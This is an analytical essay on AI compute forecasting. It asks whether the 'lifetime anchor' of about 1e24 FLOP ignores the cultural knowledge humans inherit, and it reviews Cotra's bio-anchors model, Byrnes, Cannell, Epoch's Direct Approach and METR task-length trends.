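The argument's premises are true, and the lifetime figure is too low as an estimate of the computation needed to discover a body of knowledge. Human brains have performed about 1e35 FLOP in total, and an educated adult benefits from some of that work. But forecasters want to know how much computation AI developers will have to buy. A chemistry student doesn't need to repeat the experiments behind the periodic table, and neither does a developer who has the textbooks. The argument raises the forecast only if developers must redo some of earlier generations' work.

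### One learner in two settings

Suppose engineers had a system that learned as efficiently as a human brain, and ran it for 1e24 FLOP. They could give it a library of books, recordings and videos, arranged for a beginner. Or they could give it a body and put it in a natural environment, with weather, plants and animals but no people and nothing people made.

With the library, the system could plausibly become as capable as an educated adult, since people do so with that much computation. In the natural environment, it would learn to move and find food, and might invent a few simple tools, but it would have no language or mathematics. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, expects a human brain raised by animals to produce only a smart animal. The Polar Inuit couldn't reinvent the kayak, even though they had language and remembered what kayaks were.

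If C(A | B) is the computation needed to reach ability A when starting with material B, the two cases are:

C(educated adult | inherited culture) ≈ 1e24 FLOP

C(educated adult | natural environment) = unknown; people took about 1e35 FLOP

The lifetime anchor estimates only the quantity on the first line, so it takes inherited culture as given. The quantity on the second line might be far below 1e35, because much of the computation in history had nothing to do with discovery. But it is almost certainly far above 1e24, because otherwise isolated people would reinvent much more than they do.

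Go gives a rough idea of the difference in a much simpler setting. A professional who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000 games, and would also study what earlier players had worked out. AlphaGo Zero, which had no human games to learn from, played 4.9 million, about 45 times as many. The comparison is imperfect because the program ended up stronger than any professional and learned by a different method. Most knowledge is also probably much harder to rediscover than knowledge of Go.

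### Turning a library into ability

In a discussion of his essay *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who rejects evolution as a model for AI development, imagines an adult from 30,000 BC called Grog. Grog has a database of 1,000 textbooks and must invent a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. He can look up any fact about laser safety but doesn't know what a laser is. Byrnes thinks Grog would need years of study before he could begin, and that a modern person who woke up in 2100 would be just as helpless with the textbooks of that time.

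Byrnes was arguing that language models can't learn a new field just by having its textbooks in front of them, without changes to their parameters. His example also helps explain what the lifetime anchor covers. Grog's brain is presumably about as good as a modern one, but he lacks the earlier part of the curriculum. The years of study he needs are the kind of computation that the 1e24 FLOP already includes.

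The order and selection of the material matter too. Cannell estimates that by age 30 a person has heard, read or silently thought about 3 billion words. The effective stock of text on the web is about 100,000 times as large, at about 3e14 words. Parents, teachers and editors choose much of the small share that each person gets. A reader of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) compares training an AI on unsorted reasoning to giving a middle-school pupil the lab notebooks of a million graduate students. People normally turn such notebooks into papers, then reviews, and eventually textbooks, lectures and problem sets.

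A learner that had to do this sorting itself would need much more than 1e24 FLOP. A brain reading the whole stock once, just to decide what was worth studying, would perform about 8e28 FLOP. Developers can start from existing textbooks and school curricula, and a program that uses little compute can discard most of the junk. But they benefit from the sorting only if they can pick out the well-arranged material. If they train on everything instead, they may spend compute on a good deal of text that no teacher would have assigned.

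### What the library leaves out

Writing is a poor way to pass on skills that people usually teach by demonstration, such as building a kayak. A system that has only books might have to rediscover these skills by trial and error, which would take extra computation.

Video can replace some of the demonstration. In 2022, OpenAI trained a program called VPT on 70,000 hours of video of people playing the building game Minecraft, or about eight years of nonstop play. After further training by reward, it could make diamond tools, which takes a long series of steps. The training took about 5e22 FLOP, a twentieth of the lifetime anchor. Cannell points out that most human players also copy these steps from videos rather than discover them alone. A critic suspected that VPT had mainly memorized the most common strategies, so its success is better evidence that machines can copy a skill than that they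 understand it.

A recording can't respond to a learner's mistakes as a teacher can. The lifetime anchor leaves out the computation in teachers' brains, but this omission is small. If every pupil had a private tutor for 1,000 hours a year over 12 years, the tutor's brain would perform

12,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1e15 FLOP/s ≈ 4e22 FLOP

This is about 4 percent of the lifetime anchor, or less than 0.2 percent if each teacher has a class of 25. Teaching therefore adds almost nothing to the count, even if it is essential to human ability. Even a teacher who watched the learner every second for 32 years would only double the anchor to 2e24.

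To make up for missing demonstration and correction, developers are therefore more likely to need extra money and time than extra FLOP. They may have to pay experts to check a system's work, or wait while a robot practices in real time in the physical world. Byrnes thinks it highly unlikely that a system would need tens of thousands of hours with real objects and people. He notes that people with a lifetime of real-world experience adapt to virtual reality very quickly, and he expects machines to adapt from virtual environments to the real world in the same way.

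The gap could be larger if a system has to rediscover skills that nobody recorded. There is no good estimate of how many such skills there are, or of how much computation it would take to rediscover each one.

### What babies already have

A library also can't supply whatever evolution built into the brain. The 1e24 FLOP figure would leave this out even if humans had no culture, and that omission was one of Cotra's reasons for her thousandfold increase.

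In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes describes a school of thought in which evolution built so much finely tuned machinery into the brain that the brain resembles a learning algorithm trained on millions of lifetimes of experience, not just one. If this comparison is taken literally, training on a million lifetimes would take 1e30 FLOP.

Byrnes mostly rejects this. He accepts that human intelligence depends on some fine-tuning, for example in the layout of the brain's networks and the settings that control learning, but thinks a small team of programmers could find adequate versions by trial and error. Worden's limit of roughly 10 million bits on the design of an animal's brain supports the idea that there isn't much fine-tuning to find.

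Finding the learning algorithm could still be difficult. Byrnes notes in his 2026 essay that even fairly ambitious automated searches for learning algorithms choose among options that take only about 100 bits to specify. The code for a learning algorithm contains far more information. Most of the design would therefore have to come from people who understand what they are building, as Byrnes expects. Their thinking takes little computation by the standards of these estimates, but nobody knows how many years they will need. If they fail and have to search more blindly, the lifetime figure could be much too low for reasons unrelated to culture.

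### Byrnes's defense of the anchor

Byrnes made his main case for the lifetime anchor in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He starts from four assumptions, which he says he doesn't exactly believe but wants to follow through:

- Human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm.
- That algorithm is fundamentally different from the ones that train today's neural networks.
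- People could understand it, but nobody does yet.
- Somebody eventually will, and will use it to build transformative AI.

If all this is true, most of Cotra's reasons for raising the figure no longer apply. She observed that existing models need far more data than a child. Byrnes replies that a machine running the brain's algorithm on similar data should need about as much data as the brain does. She also gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, but this adjustment fails too, because a company can't run an algorithm that no one has discovered.

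Byrnes also thinks Cotra's analogy with manufacturing counts the same inefficiency twice. He assumes that computers perform about 5e9 FLOP per joule, so a machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s uses 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a 20-watt brain. Converting neurons to FLOP therefore already accounts for the inefficiency of human technology, and multiplying by another thousand for the same reason would imply 200 megawatts. This is a good objection if engineers copy the brain's algorithm. If they use one that learns less from each example, the extra computation is a separate inefficiency, and Cotra was right to allow for it.

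He expects a well-engineered system to need less computation than a simulated brain. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which takes far longer. Similarly, one line of code for a sine wave might replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm. He also thinks 30 years of experience is more than enough, because the best 15-year-old programmers are better than most adults. Using 15 years would halve the anchor to about 5e23 FLOP.

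Byrnes concludes that it is "plausible", meaning more than about 25 percent likely, that training would cost less than $10 million. His later estimates are lower. In 2023, he argued that 1e14 FLOP/s is more than enough to run a human-level system, which over a billion seconds gives 1e23 FLOP. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that one gaming graphics card could both run and train such a system, and that training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022.

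These are guesses based largely on his views about how the brain works. He admits that he can't explain well why the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower in brains than an extrapolation from language models implies. Multiplying the lifetime anchor by 1e7 gives 1e31 FLOP, the median of Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis. The case for the anchor therefore depends heavily on whether somebody finds an algorithm that learns like a brain.

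This defense implicitly depends on culture. Byrnes expects programmers to train the system on books, YouTube videos and virtual environments, with a little real-world practice at the end. He never claims that 1e24 FLOP would be enough without access to what people have already learned, so someone can accept his whole case and also agree that the lifetime anchor leaves out most of the work behind an adult's knowledge.

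### Cannell's ranking of brains and networks

Cannell reaches a similar figure without assuming that engineers need a fundamentally new algorithm. He compares animals and neural networks by the total computation each performs while learning. For an animal, this is the computation in one lifetime up to maturity.

| System | Computation while learning (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 1e11 |
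| Honey bee | 1e17 |
| Lizard | 1e19 |
| Cat | 2e21 |
| Raven | 2e22 |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 |
| Human | 1e25 |

Cannell's figure for humans is ten times the lifetime anchor because he estimates that the brain performs about 1e16 FLOP/s. He argues that general ability rises with this quantity among well-designed systems. In 2022, he used the growth in training compute to predict that machines would match humans between 2026 and 2032, and he gave a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2032. The order of the animals in his ranking is uncontroversial, but neural networks are much harder to place among them. Readers disputed whether VPT, which Cannell compared to a cat, had anything like a cat's general ability.

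Culture matters even more in Cannell's account than in Byrnes's. He thinks the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, made larger and trained for longer, that happened to cross the threshold for language. After that, people could learn from a compressed record of their ancestors' experience, while other animals could learn only from their own. He estimates that one person takes in about 1e16 bits by age 30 and that civilization has taken in about 1e27, which is close to the first number multiplied by the 117 billion people ever born.

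Cannell's own example of a human raised by animals shows the limits of the ranking. That person's brain would perform the same 1e25 FLOP as an educated adult's, but the two would have very different abilities. Lifetime computation therefore can't explain the difference, although it may help explain why a person learns more than a cat does from the same library. Cannell's model can allow for this because he describes computation as a constraint on ability, not a guarantee of it. But when he uses 1e25 FLOP as the threshold for AGI, he assumes that the machine will get something like a human education.

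### Building knowledge from scratch

Developers would depend less on inherited culture if an AI system could create its own. Byrnes discusses this possibility in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), arguing that cultural progress requires people to generate and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those. He thinks Pope's account of culture covers only how ideas are generated and passed on.

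Byrnes gives the example of a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. Chess programs can also improve by themselves, but they have an exact test of who won, and programs that search for proofs can use software that checks every step. People developed mathematics for centuries without such software. Byrnes credits their ability to judge whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know, an ability that improves with practice.

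Byrnes answers a skeptic who cites moral philosophy and economics to argue that people make little progress without outside tests. He thinks the claim has some truth but is far too strong, because most intellectual progress combines judgment with evidence.

In his 2026 essay, Byrnes imagines sealing a country's worth of geniuses in a datacenter for 100 years, with only a virtual world to live in. He expects them to emerge with entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. He thinks AI with a brain-like learning algorithm could do the same, but doubts that language models with fixed parameters could.

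A reader of the 2026 interview objected that human progress over millennia doesn't depend on any one person learning for that long. Each generation learns what it can and gives the next a better start, and developers could likewise train each new language model on the best work of the previous one. Byrnes replied that the models would lock in their mistakes and gradually get worse. One response to him was that this happens when nobody checks the output, and that experiments and human review might prevent it. Human cultures also lock in mistakes and have made progress anyway, so such mistakes don't seem to rule out progress in principle.

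Byrnes's main evidence that a brain-like system could build knowledge from nothing is that humans invented language, mathematics, science and a world economy without outside help, while their brain design stayed essentially the same. But billions of people did this over thousands of years, so the evidence supports a compute estimate closer to 1e35 FLOP than to 1e24. It doesn't support the idea that one system could do the same with one lifetime's computation, and Byrnes doesn't say that it could. When he writes in 2025 of training a system "from scratch" on one graphics card, he means that its parameters start out random, not that it has no access to human knowledge.

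### One adult or a whole society

Whether one lifetime is the right amount to count depends on what AGI has to do. An educated adult is the obvious comparison for a system that does existing jobs. An adult like this may still be the right comparison if the system also has to produce new science, because scientists are educated adults too. Some discoveries take educated people very little further computation. Twenty mathematicians working together for a month without outside help would perform about 5e22 FLOP in total, a twentieth of what one of their brains performed while growing up.

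However, no adult could produce or even remember all of science. Byrnes estimates that everything a brain has learned comes to no more than about 100 billion bits. The effective stock of text would take up more than 10,000 times as many, even compressed to one bit per character. Much of the text is repetitive or worthless, but a society clearly knows far more than any of its members, and people make many discoveries by combining what different specialists know.

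If the target is the output of a scientific community, the amount of computation is much larger. A million people working for 100 years, roughly the population Byrnes might have in mind for his datacenter, would perform

1e6 people × 3.2e9 seconds × 1e15 FLOP/s ≈ 3e30 FLOP

This is more than a million times the lifetime anchor. Most of it would not normally count as training compute, though, because the geniuses already exist when the century begins. Developers would have to pay for this compute when they run their systems, after building them. The distinction between training and running is less clear for a system that keeps learning as it works, as people do, because its research would also be part of its training.

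Developers would also have an advantage over human societies. Bringing up a million scientists takes a million lifetimes of computation, or about 1e30 FLOP, because each child has to learn everything again. Developers could train one system, copy it, and then train each copy only in its own specialty. The initial education for a society of copies could therefore still take something like 1e24 FLOP. But copies with the same education might also share the same blind spots, whereas human culture has always drawn on a variety of people. Giving the copies different educations would restore some of that variety, but would use some of the compute saved by copying.

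## How forecasters have handled training on human text

AI developers receive inherited culture mostly as text, so a forecast of training compute should account for what that text contains. Cotra finished her report in July 2020, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-3. She often mentions text, but treats it as a quantity of data or a source of quick feedback, not as work that other people have already done. Forecasters since then have disputed her horizon lengths, her growth rates and the use of biological anchors at all, but few have tried to estimate how much computation the text saves.

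### Text in Cotra's 2020 model

Cotra uses text partly to show how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading, which gave it far more information than any person has on almost every topic, yet it was much less useful than a person in nearly every job that depends on language. She attributes this to the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same simple rule to every example, whereas a person can reason about what an example shows.

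This comparison counts all of GPT-3's training text against it. But GPT-3 also learned grammar, some history and a little programming from that text without having to discover any of it, and Cotra doesn't account for the computation this saved.

Her plan for automating customer service also starts with text. Developers would train a model on a large body of internet text until it could write sensible English, then train it on transcripts of real calls and improve it with ratings from customers or supervisors. She thought models with horizons this short, a few minutes at most, could automate more than 5 percent of economically valuable work or make it much more efficient. Much of the training would go into learning to write even vaguely sensible English, for which a model gets feedback on nearly every word.

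Cotra comes closest to crediting inherited knowledge when she discusses imitation. A system that had to learn to run a company from the results of its decisions might wait years to find out whether a decision was good. If it instead learns to act in ways that are hard to tell apart from an expert's, it gets feedback immediately. Ratings by people can also provide quick feedback. Cotra compares them to adults' approval of homework and tooth-brushing, which leads a child who only wants approval today to learn habits that will benefit them much later.

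An expert whom a model imitates has already learned what works in the long run, often from other people. Cotra's formula represents this only as a shorter horizon. If imitation replaces feedback that takes a year with feedback that takes half a minute, training compute falls about a millionfold. The formula has no term for the years the expert spent learning or for the discoveries that earlier people passed on to her. Cotra expected developers to need a lot of practice with such methods, and thought the methods were more likely to bring horizons down to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

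Text matters most if learning to predict data accounts for nearly all the compute used in training, a view that Cotra describes but doesn't fully adopt. On this view, prediction would give a model concepts that are useful for many other skills, so a little extra training would bring it to human level at them. Engineers now call the prediction stage pretraining. On the opposite view, a model must also spend perhaps 1 percent of its training on learning complicated new skills over months or years. Feedback on those skills is so slow that they would account for most of the compute, since 1 percent of a year is still more than three days, while predicting a few words takes about a second.

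Cotra also tried a compromise in which a fraction q of the training goes to skills with one-second feedback, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills with ten-second feedback, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is then about 15 minutes if q is 0.8, but 4.4 years if q is 0.2, which requires about 150,000 times as much compute. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much a model can carry over from quick tasks to slow ones. She at first leaned toward thinking that slow feedback would dominate, but ended up very uncertain. She thought this question explained much of the disagreement among the people she had talked to.

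Human text is useful for training because people have put their discoveries into it, as well as because it gives a model frequent feedback. A model could get feedback just as often by predicting the next reading of a thermometer, but it would learn something about the weather and no mathematics. Cotra doesn't measure the effect of these discoveries when she discusses her six hypotheses. Her forecast can still reflect it indirectly, since anyone who expects models to learn widely useful concepts from text has a reason to give the short-horizon hypothesis more weight.

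### Long horizons and the evolution of learning

The cultural view also affects hypotheses that don't use evolution's total computation. Cotra's case for long horizons goes roughly like this:

1. A transformative model has to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, because it will face unfamiliar jobs or research problems.
2. SGD is much less efficient than that and has not improved dramatically in decades. Developers will therefore probably need meta-learning, which means using SGD to find a model that has its own, better way of learning.
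3. Natural selection probably shaped the human ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations.
4. It may take about a generation to tell which of two similar brains learns better, so meta-learning may need feedback that takes months or years.

The genome hypothesis also assumes feedback over years, and the evolution hypothesis assumes that developers need some ability that evolution optimized. Cotra gives these two and the long-horizon hypothesis a combined 35 percent of her total weight.

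If culture accounts for most of what people can do, step 3 overstates what natural selection contributed. An adult who learns a new video game in an hour already knows about scores, maps and extra lives, so part of her speed comes from earlier learning. A model trained on a lot of text about games might have the same advantage without any feedback that takes years to arrive. Heyes suggests that people acquire their skill at social learning through culture, which would further reduce the role of natural selection. Horizons would then be shorter and the compute estimate lower.

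But most of Cotra's evidence for step 3 comes from animals without cumulative culture. Bees, mice, octopuses and crows can learn tricks that their ancestors never needed, and dogs learn over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep. Efficient learning is therefore much older than human culture. Even if culture explains the gap between people and chimpanzees, that doesn't make it easier to find a system that learns like a dog.

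Culture could even make the horizon longer, because a new way of storing grain or running a school may take decades to prove itself. If AGI has to improve on culture as well as absorb it, and can learn to do so only from results, useful feedback might take longer than Cotra's maximum of 32 years. In one training method she imagined, several copies of an agent would compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds for years at a time, so that slightly more intelligent agents did better, as she thinks happened among early humans. This resembles the start of a culture, when there are no existing texts to learn from. Developers who train on human text hope to skip that stage.

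### What the anchors do to the overall estimate

A simplified version of Cotra's model shows which of these changes matters most. It places each hypothesis's whole weight at its median, and the 10 percent for "none of these" above all of them. The cumulative weight is then 5 percent at 1e28 FLOP, 25 percent at 1e31, 35 percent at 3e33 and 65 percent at 3e34. The total passes 50 percent at the medium-horizon hypothesis, so the overall median is 3e34 FLOP.

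Suppose culture justified lowering the evolution hypothesis to 1e35 FLOP, the computation of all human brains in history, and raising the lifetime hypothesis a thousandfold, from 1e28 to 1e31 FLOP. The cut to the evolution hypothesis is much larger than the cultural argument supports by itself.

| Change to the simplified model | Overall median (FLOP) | Share at or below 1e36 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
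| None | 3e34 | 65% |
| Evolution lowered to 1e35 | 3e34 | 75% |
| Lifetime raised to 1e31 | 3e34 | 65% |
| Both of these | 3e34 | 75% |
| Ten points each moved from medium and long horizon to short | 3e33 | 75% |
| Ten points each moved from short and medium horizon to long | 1e38 | 45% |

Changing the evolution and lifetime anchors doesn't move the median, because the evolution anchor stays above 3e34 and the lifetime anchor stays below it. Lowering the evolution anchor makes very large requirements less likely, but moving weight between horizons changes the median by a factor of ten in one direction and more than 3,000 in the other. In this model, the result depends much more on how far text can replace slow feedback than on whether the two anchors account for culture correctly.

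The simplification exaggerates the jumps in the median. Each hypothesis is a wide distribution over many orders of magnitude, and the distributions overlap, so the true median would move more smoothly. The result for the two anchors is less sensitive to the choice of weights. Epoch AI's summary of the model reverses the weights used here, giving the short-horizon hypothesis 15 percent and the long-horizon one 20 percent, and the simplified median is still 3e34.

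### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten writes that Yudkowsky did so mainly because he didn't trust the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculations irrelevant. Similarly, nobody could build an airplane in 1900 but engineers could by 1920, and a forecast based on the effort that earlier methods needed would have missed the change.

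Yudkowsky also compared Cotra's report with earlier attempts to date AI from biology. He cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always put AI about 30 years away. Cotra's central date of 2050 was 30 years away when she published it. One defender of the report replied that, from what he knew of the earlier forecasts, they did little to undermine hers. A bad record among similar forecasts is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show which step in a new forecast is wrong.

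Adding culture to the model would not answer Yudkowsky's objection, because the computation done by all human brains is another historical total, and a forecaster would still have to guess how efficiently machines could do the same work. If engineers find a method that works very differently, that total may be as poor a guide to the compute needed for AGI as the total for nematodes.

Alexander sees no such change of method as of 2026. Larger training runs have kept improving models in a fairly predictable way, which favors Cotra. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if existing methods weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then, so AGI should arrive sooner than she thought. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, although the reason turned out to be faster progress with existing methods.

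### Cotra's 2022 update

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) revised the forecast from her 2020 report. She had given transformative AI about a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2036, with a median of about 2050. She now gave it 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her main reasons were that AI might need to do less than she had thought to count as transformative, that developers might manage with short-horizon training, and that the field had advanced surprisingly fast. She also mentioned reasons to expect a later arrival, including possible regulation and the huge investments that developers would need.

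Her greater confidence in short-horizon training is the same kind of change as moving weight toward the short horizon in the simplified model. This change makes text more important, because predicting text is the main task that gives feedback so quickly. But her reasons concern how models train and what they can do, not the people who made the discoveries described in the training text.

Readers of *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* asked whether there was enough text for training. One noted that Cotra's median transformative model needs about 22 trillion pieces of data, while the blogger nostalgebraist had estimated that only about 3.2 trillion tokens were publicly available. Villalobos and colleagues later estimated the effective stock of text at 4e14 tokens, about 18 times what that model needs. This comparison treats one token as one piece of data, which makes sense only for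 the shortest horizons.

Newer research on training also raised the requirement. Cotra had assumed that the amount of data grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow in proportion, a result known as "Chinchilla" after the model they trained. Cotra's median model has about 3e14 parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 6e15 tokens, or about twice as many as Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the entire web. At six FLOP per parameter for each token, training would take

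6 × 3e14 × 6e15 ≈ 1e31 FLOP

which happens to match the median of her short-horizon hypothesis. The recorded part of culture is therefore too small to train a model of that size in the most efficient way. Readers pointed out that developers could accept a less efficient run with less text, or use audio and video as well.

Another reader of the same research concluded, more hopefully, that AGI may need fewer FLOP/s than the brain. An animal can't easily get more data, because it would have to live longer or take in information faster. Evolution may therefore have made brains larger than they would need to be if data were plentiful. If so, a much smaller model could match the brain by reading far more than any person does.

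Someone else replied that ability depends mainly on total computation. On this view, a small model can catch up with a large one by training for longer, using about the same total computation, but it will then be slower to learn anything new. That would be a serious disadvantage for a transformative model, which Cotra expected to learn new skills on the job.

One comment in the discussion did treat text as inherited knowledge. Its writer estimated that a person learns from about 1e10 bits of carefully chosen text, out of about 1e12 bits that humanity has accumulated. That record in turn condenses some 1e26 bits of experience from everyone who has ever lived. On this view, an individual human's intelligence grows somewhat with the size of humanity, unlike an animal's with the size of its species. These are very rough estimates of information, and the writer didn't convert them into compute.

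### Restoring the lifetime hypothesis

Some forecasters have argued for giving the lifetime hypothesis more weight because of what language models can do. Cotra had given it less weight partly because nobody had yet built a transformative model with so little compute. A 2022 online discussion with Rohin Shah and others included an argument for dropping this discount, based on Google's language model PaLM, which could do many new tasks after seeing only a few examples. If a different way of training might get much more out of the same data and compute, a shortage of compute was no longer the obvious explanation for the lack of a transformative model, because developers might not have found the right algorithm.

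An objection in the same discussion was that bees can also learn from a few examples, so the ability doesn't show that a model is close to human intelligence. Cotra had similarly said that GPT-3 could learn tasks from examples, but mostly ones that a person would understand from the description alone and finish in under a minute.

Another participant thought that because the internet is "big and weird", a model may encounter more novelty per FLOP than a person does, and may generalize better as a result. This argument is closer to the cultural view than Cotra's comparison of reading times, because it depends on what the text contains. Nobody in the discussion estimated the size of this possible benefit.

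The discussion also produced a test to distinguish the lifetime hypothesis from Cotra's original forecast. Both predict that models will keep getting better at short tasks, but only someone who favors the lifetime hypothesis should expect models that are excellent at short tasks to manage much longer ones with little extra training. The person who proposed the test admitted that it is hard to apply, because Cotra's model also predicts some of this generalization and doesn't specify how much to expect at each stage.

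One critic thought 5 percent was far too little for the lifetime hypothesis. He proposed spreading about 85 percent of the probability evenly over every order of magnitude between what developers could already afford and evolution's 1e41 FLOP. Each order of magnitude would then get about 5 percent, and the range that the lifetime hypothesis covers would get about 25 percent. If the lifetime hypothesis gets 25 percent in the simplified model and the other hypotheses' weights shrink in proportion, the weights add up to just under 49 percent by 3e33 FLOP, so the median stays at 3e34.

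### Models that start with culture

A forum post about the speed of AI progress uses the cultural view more directly. It argues that human ancestors at first had neither the skills to learn from one another nor much to learn. They couldn't build up a culture without those skills, and there was little selection for the skills without a culture. Once both began to grow, each made the other more valuable, and human abilities increased very quickly.

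Language models, by contrast, start with a huge amount of culture already available on the internet. Training favors the ability to use it from the beginning, and the stock of knowledge stays roughly constant until AI systems begin to add to it. On this view, which extends Christiano's argument about late selection, AI is therefore likely to improve steadily and not to repeat the human jump.

The author accepts that a model's ability to use culture might still improve suddenly, even though the cultural material was available all along. One reader objected that text is only one kind of data, and that a new source of data could accelerate AI much as farming accelerated human culture by creating dense populations.

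The paper doesn't estimate how much compute a model needs to learn from existing culture. A forecaster would need that estimate to replace the lifetime anchor.

### The Direct Approach

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch tried to estimate that amount without relying on biology. They ask how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing nobody could distinguish from a person's. If a model could write scientific papers that passed this test, it could presumably do much of a scientist's intellectual work. The compute needed to train it is meant as an upper bound, since a model might be just as useful without writing exactly as people do.

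Their method uses the errors that language models make when they predict text. Even a perfect predictor would make some, because people don't write predictably. What matters is a model's excess error, r, which is the average amount per token by which it falls short of perfect prediction. An ideal judge who compares the model with human writers gains r units of evidence from each token, so the number of tokens the judge needs is about

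tokens needed ≈ ln(odds) / r

To reach odds of 100 to 1, the ideal judge needs about 4.6 units of evidence. If r, the evidence per token, is 0.01, the judge needs 460 tokens, or about a page of text. If r is 0.001, the judge needs 4,600 tokens, about the length of a short paper. Researchers have measured how r falls as training compute rises, so they can extend the trend to estimate the compute at which even a whole paper would not be enough for the judge to identify the model. Human judges need more text than the ideal judge, which lowers the compute required.

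In this method, human discoveries are part of what the model has to imitate. Like the lifetime anchor, the estimate takes culture as given. But Barnett and Besiroglu don't have to assume that machines learn as efficiently as people, because they use the measured performance of language models.

Their approach works only if the trend holds far beyond the runs that researchers have measured, and a low average error can hide rare mistakes that ruin an argument. Papers also leave out most of the failed experiments and abandoned ideas behind their results. A model might write convincing papers of a familiar kind and still be unable to make a discovery that isn't already in its training text.

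### Why 2050 came out too late

Alexander attributes Cotra's late date mainly to underestimating the speed of progress, not to her anchors. He relies on John Crox, who in 2025 used growth rates measured by Epoch to assess a related model by Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. With the measured rates, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for AGI instead of the original 2043.

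Cotra's biggest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model, and she relied mainly on a study of image classifiers. Over seven years, the compute needed to match one early classifier had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly measure and improve a system that doesn't exist yet. Alexander points to later research that found algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an old image classifier was an easy task.

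These growth rates also mean that the anchors have little effect on the date. GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP to train, so the simplified model's median of 3e34 is 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. Starting in 2020, effective compute would grow that much in about 21 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, but in about 11 years at 10.7-fold. Moving weight toward short horizons because models can learn from text lowered the median by one order of magnitude, from 3e34 to 3e33. At the faster rate, that would bring the date forward by only about a year.

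The estimated rate of algorithmic progress may also include some of the benefit of culture. If developers choose better text or put it in a better order, a model needs less compute to reach the same level, and researchers may count this as algorithmic progress. Cotra's low estimate of the rate would then partly reflect an underestimate of how well developers could use what people have written, though Alexander doesn't suggest this.

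Alexander is less convincing on horizon length. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take skilled people. Alexander notes that models could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. Since AGI had not arrived, he considers Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis ruled out.

Cotra's horizon is the time before a model gets feedback during training, which can be much shorter than the tasks the model later completes. A model that can work for hours after learning mainly from feedback on single words is therefore evidence for her short-horizon hypothesis. That hypothesis has a median estimate of 1e31 FLOP, and no training run has come close to that amount.

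Alexander argues more broadly that a single wrong number can make a forecast badly wrong. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the ones most forecasters now consider likely. Marius Hobbhahn had warned that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for several uncertain growth rates. Those rates caused a much larger error than the model's treatment of culture did.

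### Forecasts from task length

Many newer forecasts use no biological anchor and start from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. One of them, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, assumes that this length doubles every 170 days. At that rate, models would complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time after about four years. AI research might then speed up substantially, because AI systems could do much of the work.

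Progress has since looked faster. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time for tasks at the same 80 percent reliability at about 4.2 months. At that rate, the eight to nine doublings that take four years at 170 days each would take about three years, and month-long tasks would arrive in 2028 instead of 2029. Extrapolating this far is risky, and METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours. Redwood Research was also unsure about forecasting four years ahead, because growth in compute may slow by then, though progress in task length could also accelerate.

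These forecasts don't require assigning an amount of compute to culture, because every model in METR's trend has already learned from human text and the benefit is part of the starting point. But the trend combines gains from text with other gains, and one kind may last longer than the other. If developers run short of good text, for example, improvements that depend on more of it could slow while others continue.

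Redwood Research's analysis suggests that the balance was already shifting in 2025 from pretraining towards reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. GPT-5 probably did not have a much better pretrained model behind it than earlier systems, which is some evidence that OpenAI expected less from further pretraining than from reinforcement learning. This shift also makes it harder to test the lifetime hypothesis against Cotra's original forecast. If models manage longer tasks because developers train them on longer tasks, that ability does not come just from learning to predict text, which is a short-horizon task.

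## What models trained on human text show about the two figures

A model trained on human text acquires knowledge that people have accumulated, without an evolutionary history or a childhood, so it is the closest thing to a test of the cultural argument. Developers have already used far more computation to train such models than a person's brain performs between birth and adulthood. The models can answer questions about more subjects than any person can, but they haven't transformed the economy.

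### Runs larger than a lifetime

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5e26 FLOP, or 500 times the lifetime anchor. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a run that kept to the trend would have reached about 3e27 FLOP by September 2026.

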